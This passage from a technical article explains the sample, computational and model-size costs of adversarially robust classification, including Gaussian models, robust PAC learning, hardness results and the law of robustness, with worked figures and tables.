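Now let the coordinates of θ be random Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and let ε = 0.5. That is half the typical signal and far smaller than the noise. Each coordinate of w has variance 1 + σ²/n, and the average size of a Gaussian number is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So, to a good approximation,

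$$w\cdot\theta \approx d,\qquad \|w\| \approx \sqrt{d\,(1+\sigma^2/n)},\qquad \sum_i|w_i| \approx 0.80\,d\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}.$$

With one example, √(1 + 55.4) is 7.51. The mean score is 3,072 and its standard deviation is 7.44 × 55.4 × 7.51 ≈ 3,100, which gives a clean accuracy of Φ(0.99), or 84%. The sum of the |w_i| is about 18,400, compared with 2,450 for θ itself. Half of 18,400 is about 9,200, three times the mean score, so robust accuracy is Φ(−1.98), or 2.4%. Averaging more examples gives:

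| Examples | Mean score | Standard deviation of score | Attacker's shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 3,100 | 9,206 | 83.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3,072 | 1,055 | 3,135 | 99.8% | 47.6% |
| 22 | 3,072 | 774 | 2,299 | over 99.99% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 3,072 | 514 | 1,528 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| θ known exactly | 3,072 | 413 | 1,226 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

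Reaching 84% accuracy under attack thus takes 22 examples, compared with one for the same accuracy on clean inputs. The noise left in w does little harm on clean inputs, because it points in a direction unrelated to θ and its effects on the score largely cancel, but an attacker can make them all add up. With ten examples, the classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs but still fails on more than half of them under attack.

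The √d growth also follows from these formulas. Robust accuracy passes 50% when the attacker's shift equals the mean score. For ε = 0.5, this happens at n = √d/(2π − 1), which is 10.5 examples at d = 3,072 and 73 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 49 times as many values.

This worked example is noisier than the theorems allow, so one training example gives 84% accuracy rather than 99%. Plain averaging needs 22 training examples for robustness, but a learner that sets its smallest weights to zero can manage with fewer because it leaves the attacker less to exploit.

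Almost all of the extra examples are needed because *every* allowed change must be harmless. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 208 after one example, and accuracy would barely change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a related theorem for specially constructed sets of classifiers, where a learner that tolerates failure on a small fraction of the allowed changes can learn from as few examples as one that ignores attacks.

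### Why a better algorithm doesn't help

The lower bound covers every algorithm, including deep networks with unlimited computing power. To prove it, suppose again that θ has random Gaussian coordinates. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average w shrunk towards zero, μ = n/(σ² + n) · w. Given only these examples, the distribution of new positive inputs is centred at μ, and that of new negative inputs is equally wide and centred at −μ.

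If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero, so any classifier, however it was trained, gets half of the inputs wrong on average. When n is small, the coordinates of μ have a standard deviation of about √n/σ, and the largest of the d coordinates in size is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works when n is below a constant times ε²σ²/log d. Since σ² is of order √d, this threshold is of order ε²√d/log d.

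An attacker who knows only the training data can choose one shift per class that defeats every learning algorithm. This is a simple case of what Szegedy and colleagues saw in 2013, when adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in another.

In the worked example, though, the bound is weak. Its exact version guarantees a robust error of at least 29% after one example, but after two the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. The bound proves how the number of examples needed for robustness grows in high dimensions, but not that 22 are necessary at d = 3,072.

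Later papers extended the result. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a gap for linear classifiers when the classes are well separated, so the gap does not require the clouds to overlap. It also reports that *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) gives tight upper and lower bounds for two Gaussian classes in any norm (any of the usual measures of the size of a change).

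### A model in which one rounding step is enough

Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Each class has a hidden pattern of signs, and the two patterns are opposites. Each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. If d = 3,072 and coordinates match about two thirds of the time, one example again gives at least 99% clean accuracy.

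Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples for robust classification, up to a logarithmic factor, when ε is comparable to τ. Once ε exceeds 3τ, about 0.5 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, regardless of how much training data is used.

The problem disappears if we add a non-linear step that rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before applying the linear classifier. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 cannot push any of them across zero, so rounding restores the original input exactly. Clean and robust accuracy are then equal, and one training example is enough for both.

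Architecture can therefore replace additional data, but only when it fits the distribution. Rounding works here because the designer already knows that true inputs take only two values. No such step exists for the Gaussian data, where the lower bound also applies to non-linear classifiers. Without an attacker, the two models are equally easy to learn, so one cannot tell from clean accuracy which kind of data one has.

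Handwritten digits are a natural test because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a digit classifier with fixed thresholds, and the network then needed far fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, the thresholds alone brought it close to the best published robustness of the time. The change gave the network a useful starting assumption but no new abilities, since the original network could in principle have learned the same thresholds. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have many intermediate pixel values that an attacker can push across a threshold.

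### Measurements on images

To test whether real data behave like the Gaussian model, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested subsets of three image collections: the MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and kept the best result for each subset size and attack strength. In all three collections, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough for the curves to flatten, and its clean accuracy levelled off well before its robust accuracy did.

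These curves show only that adversarial training of convolutional networks needs more data, whereas the theorem covers every algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound may not hold for real images. The noise in real images may be much smaller than in the model. The bound also applies to an algorithm that must work for most possible values of θ, but an algorithm with built-in knowledge of images only has to work for the values that occur.

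### Paying with unlabelled examples

In 2019 two groups independently showed that most of the extra examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues used self-training, an old method that in the Gaussian model has three steps:

1. Average the few labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Let it label a large number of unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Average the inputs again, this time with the pseudo-labels.

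Wrong pseudo-labels do little damage. A correctly labelled input contributes +θ to the new average and a wrongly labelled one contributes −θ. In the worked example, one labelled input gives a first classifier that is right 84% of the time, so the signal in the new average is (0.84 − 0.16)θ = 0.68θ, which has the same direction as θ but is shorter. To compensate, the learner needs about 1/0.68², or 2.2, times as many inputs. One labelled input and about 48 unlabelled ones are therefore about as useful as 22 labelled inputs.

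Carmon and colleagues proved the general version, that as many labels as clean accuracy requires, plus a constant multiple of the usual number of inputs, are enough for high robust accuracy. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that a single label and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs suffice in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues. The total number of inputs still grows as √d, so robust learning still needs more data than standard learning, but the extra data can be unlabelled and therefore cheaper to collect.

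For neural networks, the first classifier gets ordinary training and the final one gets adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used a classifier to select the images that looked most like each CIFAR-10 class, and excluded any close to a test image. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The new model later scored about three points lower under AutoAttack. The same images with ordinary training in both stages gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra data improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

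The house numbers allow a cleaner comparison, because the extra images there do have labels that the researchers can hide. At a limit of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

| Training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% |
| The same plus 531,000 unlabelled images | 86.0% |
| The same 604,000 images, all labelled | 86.4% |

The images themselves were worth 10.7 points and their labels another 0.4.

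Uesato and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10 with very few labels. Training on 4,000 labelled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when the labels of those images were also used. Even when the first classifier mislabelled 48% of the images, the final network beat the best one trained without unlabelled data by 6.3 points.

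Their explanation splits robust error into mistakes on the clean image and answers that change under attack. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the second part was much larger. Checking whether an answer changes requires no label. This explains well why rough pseudo-labels are enough, though it also implies that the method helps less once clean mistakes dominate.

Unlabelled data still has to be relevant. In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues considered a pool in which only a fraction α of the inputs carries any signal. The number of relevant inputs needed then grows by a factor of 1/α, so a pool that is half irrelevant must be about four times as large as a fully relevant one. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. With 200,000 images from the web collection, one of their networks reached 62.18% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack. With 500,000, robust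 accuracy fell to 58.04%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. They attribute the drop to the larger share of images that belong to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues benefited from a pool of the same size, which they had filtered with a classifier trained to recognise images outside those classes.

Selection can also make the pool smaller. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) selected 10% of a 500,000-image pool. When only 1% or 10% of CIFAR-10 was labeled, selecting images with CLIP, a model already trained on other data, gave better robust accuracy than selecting them with a model trained for the purpose. Generated images have since largely replaced such pools on CIFAR-10.

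### When more data hurts

Extra training data can hurt performance even when all of it is relevant and correctly labelled. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found cases in which adversarially trained classifiers get steadily worse on unaltered inputs as the training set grows.

Their clearest proof uses points arranged in columns. Each column has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and the classifier chooses a cut-off height for each column. Adversarial training moves the cut-off far enough from a training point that the attacker cannot move the point across it. If ε is more than 2μ, the cut-off ends up beyond the column's other point, and the classifier gets that point wrong even without an attack. In columns without training data, the cut-off stays at zero and both points are classified correctly. Each additional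 example therefore raises the expected error. But no classifier could be robust to an attacker this strong, who can move a point past its counterpart in the other class, so the harm comes from training for an impossible goal.

Min and colleagues also report three regimes in the Gaussian model with a linear loss and a signal of μ per coordinate. When ε is well below μ, more data always helps. When ε is just below μ, the test loss falls, rises, and then falls again as the training set grows. When ε is μ or more, additional data always hurts beyond some point.

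The derivation of that middle regime appears to contain an error. For each coordinate, training minimises −wu + ε|w|, where u is the average of the labelled training values. If u lies between 0 and ε, the minimum is at w = 0, but their formula gives w its most negative value. With w = 0, the loss falls steadily for every ε below μ and still eventually rises for ε above μ. Their simulations with a different loss showed a temporary rise when ε was between 0.7 and 1.0 and μ was 1, so the effect may still exist in other settings.

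Robust accuracy can also fall. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model with "hard" examples, whose class signal is weaker than the attacker's limit. Adding more hard examples to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy. When examples are scarce, adversarial training can be worse than no defence. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) tested this on reduced versions of CIFAR-10 with an attacker who masks a 2-by-2-pixel patch. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few training images, and a lower one only when there were many.

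## How many examples robust learning needs in the worst case

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to one kind of data, two Gaussian clouds. Developers rarely know which distribution their data come from, so learning theorists usually ask how many examples are enough for *every* distribution. For robust learning, this question was open until 2026, when two papers proved that the number is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The known results on how much computation a robust learner needs are much less encouraging.

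### PAC learning and VC dimension

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives n independent examples from an unknown distribution and a class, which is a fixed set of candidate classifiers, such as all linear ones. Whatever the distribution, the learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. In the realisable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the learner must return a classifier with error at most α. In the agnostic case, the class may contain no perfect classifier, and the learner's error only has to be within α of that of the best one in the class.

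For a class of K classifiers, about (1/α) ln(K/δ) examples are enough. Most useful classes are infinite, so this formula gives no finite bound for them, but many are still easy to learn. Suppose a medical test produces one number, and each classifier predicts "ill" when the number is at least some cut-off. The learner sets its cut-off at the lowest value among the ill patients in the training set. It then errs only on ill patients whose values lie between the true cut-off and the learned one. For the error to exceed α, no training example can fall in the strip just above the true cut-off that contains a share α of all patients. For n examples, the probability of this is at most (1 − α)^n, so (1/α) ln(1/δ) examples are enough. For 5% error and 99% confidence, this is 93 examples, compared with the 231 that the general formula gives for 1,000 classifiers.

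Cut-offs are easy to learn because they produce few labellings. A cut-off can label a single patient either way, but with two patients, no cut-off labels the lower value "ill" and the higher one "healthy". A class *shatters* a set of k points if its classifiers produce all 2^k labellings of those points. Its *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1. Intervals, which predict "ill" between two limits, have VC dimension 2, because no interval labels three increasing values ill, healthy, ill. Linear classifiers that take the sign of w·x on d inputs have VC dimension d.

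A result known as Sauer's lemma explains why this number matters. On q points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{q}{j}\;\le\;\Big(\frac{eq}{d}\Big)^{d}\qquad (q\ge d)$$

labellings. For cut-offs and ten patients that is 11 labellings out of 1,024. The count grows as a power of q instead of exponentially, so a classifier that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck. In ordinary PAC learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the best possible number of examples is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/α in the realisable case and (d + ln(1/δ))/α² in the agnostic case.

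### Choosing the best classifier in the class can fail

In the robust version, the learner knows the perturbation set U(x) of every input x, and its classifier must have *robust* error at most α. Theorists want to know how many examples are enough for any choice of U, even when the sets U(x) are infinite.

The obvious method, robust empirical risk minimisation, is to pick the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of it. When there is no attacker, the ordinary version, which picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, is close to optimal. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the robust version can fail completely, even for a class of VC dimension one.

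The example uses 3n points, where n is the number of training examples. The points' perturbation sets do not overlap, and the correct label is always +1. Each classifier outputs +1 except at n "holes", where it outputs −1. Each hole is a perturbed version of a different one of the 3n points. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n points, and no two classifiers share a hole.

This class cannot shatter any two inputs, so its VC dimension is at most one. If both inputs are holes of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are holes of different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1.

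If the data is spread evenly over the 2n points where one classifier has no holes, that classifier has zero robust error. The learner sees at most n of those points, and the training set gives it no way to tell the unseen ones from the n points that never occur. Any classifier it picks from the class has n holes, and on average at least half of them fall on points that do occur, so the expected robust error is at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a probability of at least 1/7 that the robust error exceeds 1/8. They combined such constructions for every n into a single class of VC dimension one that no learner restricted to returning a member of the class can robustly learn, however much data it gets.

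A learner without that restriction can solve the example easily. At most one classifier has a hole at any given input, so a majority vote of any three classifiers is right everywhere. The vote is not in the class, because every member has holes. Theorists call a learner "proper" if it always returns a member of the class and "improper" if it may return something else, such as a vote.

Montasser and colleagues then proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their learner uses boosting. It applies robust training to many small subsets of about d examples, and in each round gives more weight to altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. It stops when, for every allowed change to every training example, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right, and then discards some of the classifiers. The vote of those that remain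 can be reconstructed from a small part of the training set yet is robust on all of it, so its success there is unlikely to be luck.

The 2019 guarantee requires about d·d*/α examples, ignoring logarithms, where d* is the *dual* VC dimension. This reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers, and is the largest number k of classifiers whose answers can form all 2^k possible patterns as the input varies. For cut-offs it is 1, because no value lies above the higher of two cut-offs and below the lower. For linear classifiers it is of the same order as d. In general it can reach 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for a class of VC dimension ten. The number of examples in the guarantee could therefore be exponential in d, and whether robust learning needed that many stayed open for seven years.

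### Voting over random subsamples

It does not. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published in August, replaced boosting with bagging, a much simpler method that Leo Breiman proposed in 1996. The learner works as follows:

1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
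3. Find a classifier in the class with no robust errors on this draw.
4. Repeat on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) times, and return the majority vote.

In the realisable case, the vote's robust error is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n. The dual VC dimension affects only the number of repetitions. The 2019 learner needed on the order of n^d runs of robust training, followed by sequential boosting rounds. Bagging needs far fewer runs, and all of them can happen in parallel.

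A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same bound independently with a different way of drawing the subsamples. They toss a coin for each training example and keep it if the coin lands heads. They also settled the agnostic case. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, a version of their learner has robust error at most

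$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a fixed constant. When R* is zero the square root disappears and the realisable bound remains. Montasser's own agnostic bound is slightly weaker, with an extra factor of (log n)² multiplying d.

These bounds cannot improve by more than a constant factor, because U(x) might contain only x, which makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning, where matching lower bounds are known. Particular perturbation sets can make the problem much easier. If an attacker can replace any input with any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust. A single example is then enough to tell which answer is right, even if the class contains every possible function and so has infinite VC dimension.

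### Why the vote makes few mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realisable case needs little more than counting. For each subset A of the n training examples, let h_A be the classifier that robust training returns on A. h_A makes no robust errors on A. The idealised learner takes a vote among the classifiers h_A for all 2^n subsets.

We can estimate its error by leaving out each example in turn, taking the vote over all subsets of the remaining examples, and testing that vote on the omitted example under attack. The claim is that the number of examples on which the vote fails, q, is at most 60d, regardless of n.

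1. For each of the q failures, fix one altered input z_i in U(x_i) that the vote gets wrong.
2. Half of all subsets leave out example i. The vote over them is wrong at z_i, so at least half of their classifiers are wrong there. That makes at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets, and an average subset therefore gets at least q/4 of the altered inputs wrong.
3. No subset gets more than q wrong. For the average to reach q/4, at least one sixteenth of all subsets must get q/5 or more wrong.
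4. Record for each of these subsets which altered inputs its classifier gets wrong. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (eq/d)^d such patterns if q is larger than d. Some single pattern, with at least q/5 errors, must therefore come from at least 2^n / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
5. If h_A is wrong at z_i, then A does not contain example i, since robust training on example i would have made the classifier right at z_i. Every subset with this pattern thus leaves out the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that.

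Comparing the last two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. With d = 1, it already fails at q = 60, where the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,609. The same comparison rules out every q above 60d for larger d.

The argument uses the attack only to choose the z_i, so the size of the perturbation set makes no difference. The argument does not work for a single robustly trained classifier. In the example with holes, each classifier fails at a different altered version of a point, so no single z_i accounts for many failures. A vote, however, is wrong at z only if about half of its members are wrong there.

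Since a new example is drawn the same way as the training examples, the expected robust error of the vote is at most about 60d/n. For a class of VC dimension one, this bound requires 1,200 examples to guarantee 5% error, compared with 93 in the cut-off example, so the constant 60 is probably far from the true one. A guarantee that holds with high probability requires another vote, over learners trained on the first n/4 examples, the first n/4 + 1, and so on. Each of these learners can use a random sample of the 2^n subsets, since training on all of them is infeasible. The sample needs on the order of d* + log(n/δ) subsets.

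These results do not directly explain how deep networks behave. The VC dimension of a network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with 300 million weights the bound requires far more examples than the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, with or without an attacker. The theorems also assume exact robust training, which nobody can do on such a network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest training several networks adversarially on random halves of the data and testing whether a vote among them reduces robust overfitting.

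### Why the two-Gaussian gap survives

The 2026 theorems are consistent with the Gaussian model, in which robust accuracy needs on the order of √d examples and clean accuracy needs one, because the theorems cover the worst case and the Gaussian model describes one particular kind of data. Linear classifiers on 3,072 inputs have VC dimension 3,072, so the worst-case guarantee is on the order of thousands of examples for both ordinary and robust learning. Learning in the Gaussian model takes far fewer. In the earlier worked example, clean accuracy needed one example and robust accuracy needed 22.

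The theorems compare how many examples ordinary and robust learners need, each on its own hardest distribution. They do not bound how many more examples robust learning needs on a distribution that is easy for an ordinary learner.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, had already observed that the Gaussian task needs at most about d examples. Its hard cases are roughly 2^d distributions, one for each choice of signs for the coordinates of θ. If each has its own robust classifier, the learner has K = 2^d candidates, and ln K is about 0.69d. They extended the argument to data in which each class is close to the output of some neural network. The number of examples needed for robust learning then grows roughly as the number of that network's weights times its number of layers.

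Image classification looks more like the easy case than the worst one, because networks learn it from far fewer examples than their VC dimension. Robust training on photographs could therefore need far more data than ordinary training without contradicting the 2026 theorems. The theorems exclude a general law that robustness multiplies the number of examples needed in the worst case.

### The number of training runs

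Montasser proved that the large number of training runs in bagging is sometimes unavoidable. The result covers any learner that can access the class only by submitting data sets and receiving robustly trained classifiers, which it may then combine in any way. For every d, there are classes with dual VC dimension 2^(d+1) − 1 on which such a learner needs at least that many runs, or 2,097,151 when d = 20. With one run fewer, its robust error in some case exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many training examples it has. In ordinary learning, a majority vote over three runs is optimal for every class.

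For example, when d = 1, two runs are too few and three are needed. The class has many classifiers, and at most one of them is wrong on any input. Suppose two runs have returned classifiers 1 and 2. Consider an input with correct label +1 on which only classifier 1 is wrong, and another with correct label −1 on which only classifier 2 is wrong. Classifier 1 outputs −1 on both inputs and classifier 2 outputs +1 on both, so no rule for combining their outputs can tell the two inputs apart. Every other classifier in the class labels both inputs correctly, so a third classifier would break the tie. The proof shuffles the names of the inputs so that the learner cannot identify them in some other way.

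For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can be wrong on the same input, so a majority vote needs 2^(d+1) − 1 different classifiers to guarantee a correct answer.

This lower bound needs no unproved assumption about computation, because it limits the information the learner can get, not how fast it can compute. But the bound applies to classes constructed to prove it, and a learner that could inspect the class directly might do better. For linear classifiers, d* is of the same order as d, and for networks of simple threshold units it grows only as a power of d.

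### Tasks with enough data and too much computation

Each of those runs may be infeasible. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data is sufficient but the computation is intractable, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. People classify images fairly robustly, which counts against the first reason, and the sample bounds above count against the second. To show that the third is possible, they constructed a task with sufficient data but intractable computation.

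In this task, the inputs of both classes look like a Gaussian cloud in almost every direction. Along a few hidden directions, the values bunch around particular points, which differ between the two classes. The bunches are positioned and weighted to match the mean, variance and many higher moments of a Gaussian. A classifier that knows the hidden directions can separate the classes and withstand attacks. In principle, an algorithm can find these directions by testing every candidate, using a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. But an algorithm that measures only averages over the data can barely distinguish the data from a Gaussian.

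They then added one more input value, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. This makes ordinary learning trivial, since a linear classifier can separate the classes using that value alone. An attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference, so a robust learner must still solve the original hard problem.

The proof of hardness applies to the *statistical query* model, in which an algorithm has no access to individual examples. It queries the average of some function over the data distribution and receives an answer with a small error. Gradient descent on a training loss fits this description, as do most standard learning methods. Learning the task robustly takes a number of queries exponential in a power of the number of inputs, even when the answers are extremely precise. The result needs no further assumption, but it doesn't cover every algorithm.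 Nearest-neighbour classification falls outside the model, for example, and for solving linear equations over finite fields, an algorithm outside the model is known to be exponentially faster. Bubeck and colleagues believe that their task is hard for all algorithms but could not prove it.

Six months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covered all polynomial-time algorithms (those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) under a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings that a generator produces from a short random seed and a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly tell the classes apart. Without the primes, this is infeasible under the *quadratic residuosity assumption*, which is roughly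 that no fast algorithm can recognise squares modulo N when the factors of N are unknown.

Few examples are needed, because the secret has only as many bits as N and the bound for K candidates applies again. Robust classifiers exist because the generated strings are extremely rare among all strings. A typical random string differs from every generated string in a large share of its bits, so an attacker would have to change that many bits. As before, an extra value that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

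In this short paper, Bubeck and colleagues claim that the task has a classifier that is both highly robust and fast to compute once the primes are known. They cite one argument for robustness and another for speed, but do not show that a single classifier has both properties. The natural fast test reads the seed at the start of the string and checks whether the rest follows from it. An attacker who may change a fixed share of the bits can overwrite the whole seed, because the seed is a vanishing share of a long string. This gap does not affect how hard it is to find a robust classifier, but it leaves open whether one would be usable if somebody supplied it.

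Both tasks are artificial. Neither paper proves that natural data such as photographs have this structure, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI systems refuted in October 2026. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be true, needs time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), apart from a polynomial factor, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic gave a second refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$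 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

None of the hardness results for robust learning described here relies on ETH. The bounds on training runs and statistical queries are unconditional within their models, so they would hold even if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check was also quick to solve.

The cryptographic result is more vulnerable because it assumes that quadratic residuosity is hard, which is unproved and would be false if P equalled NP. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is much slower than that. Factoring N is enough to break the assumption, and the best factoring methods were already faster than 2^(cn) before 2026. Translating the problem into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm would take longer than using those methods. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from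 the algorithm's parameters that it is just an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

P versus NP remains open, and *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, still lists codebreaking as something that might require a proof that P equals NP. A large quantum computer would threaten this assumption more directly, since Shor's algorithm could factor N quickly. The 2018 task would then no longer be evidence that robust learning is hard for every efficient algorithm, though the statistical-query bound would be unaffected.

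## How large a model must be to fit data smoothly

Robustness can require a larger model, as well as more data and computation. A model usually needs only about n adjustable numbers to fit n training labels, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the labels *smoothly* can require more, by a factor as large as the number of values in each input.

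### The Lipschitz constant and the law

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the most its output can change per unit change of input:

$$L = \sup_{x\neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

with straight-line (ℓ2) distance in the denominator. A small L guarantees robustness. Suppose the sign of f gives the predicted class and f equals +1 on some photograph. An attacker has to lower the output by 1 to change the class, and a change of length r lowers it by at most Lr, so r must be at least 1/L. That is 0.5 for L = 2, but only 0.02 for L = 50.

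The converse fails, because a large L means only that f is steep *somewhere*, possibly far from any real input.

The law of robustness applies to a model with p parameters and n training examples, each with d input values and a noisy label between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by a fixed margin, then with high probability

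$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. A model with about n parameters therefore has an L of at least about √d, and L can stay constant only if p is of order nd. For the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, these figures are an L of about 55 and a model of about 154 million parameters.

The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost always at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. We can therefore build a function with a hill at each training input labeled +1 and a hollow at each input labeled −1, all of radius ½ and height or depth 1. The hills and hollows do not overlap, so the function fits every label, and its steepest slope is 2. Storing it takes n(d + 1) numbers, since each of the n examples has d coordinates and one label. Bubeck and Sellke use a similar construction,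 and cover smaller models by first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions.

This function is useless for prediction because a new random input almost always falls outside every hill and hollow, where the output is zero. The law is about fitting training data, so a model can be smooth and large enough to fit that data without being able to predict the outputs for new inputs.

### Assumptions and proof

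The theorem has three main assumptions:

- **Label noise.** The inputs do not fully determine the labels. Without this assumption every label could be +1, and a constant function with one parameter would fit them with L = 0.
- **Isoperimetry.** Every smooth function of the input is close to its own average almost all the time. Precisely, for some constant c and every function with Lipschitz constant L,

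$$P\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

- **Bounded parameters.** The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change to them changes the output only slightly.

Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or cube satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. For a Gaussian scaled so that samples have typical length 1, c = 1. At d = 3,072, a function with L = 1 then differs from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million.

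The idea of the proof is easiest to see when a coin toss decides whether each label is +1 or −1 and the model must fit the labels exactly.

1. Take a single function f with Lipschitz constant L. Its average is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most 2e^(−d/(2cL²)).
2. About half of the n examples have that label. The inputs are independent, so the chance that f fits all of them is roughly e^(−nd/(4cL²)).
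3. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. It is negligible unless ln N is at least about nd/(4cL²).
4. Rounding each of the p parameters to one of k values leaves N = k^p functions, so ln N = p ln k. Some function can therefore fit only if L is at least about √(nd/(4cp ln k)).

The full proof assumes only that the model's training error is below the noise level, which is a weaker condition than an exact fit. The outputs of such a model must correlate with the noise in the labels, and those of a fixed smooth function rarely do.

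Step 4 fails if parameters can be arbitrarily large, because one enormous number can index a list of all the functions one might want. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one free parameter. Its L is at most of order d^(3/2), yet with high probability it can fit at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points. However, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise linear units and no limit on the weights. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. At a point that lies on only one crease, no other unit can cancel the change in slope, so the slope jumps by the full size of the crease. This jump is at most 2L because the slope lies between −L and L. A smooth network can therefore be rewritten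 with moderate weights, however large the original ones were.

Distillation, which compresses a large network into a small one, does not avoid the law either. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the size of the original network improves the small network's bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

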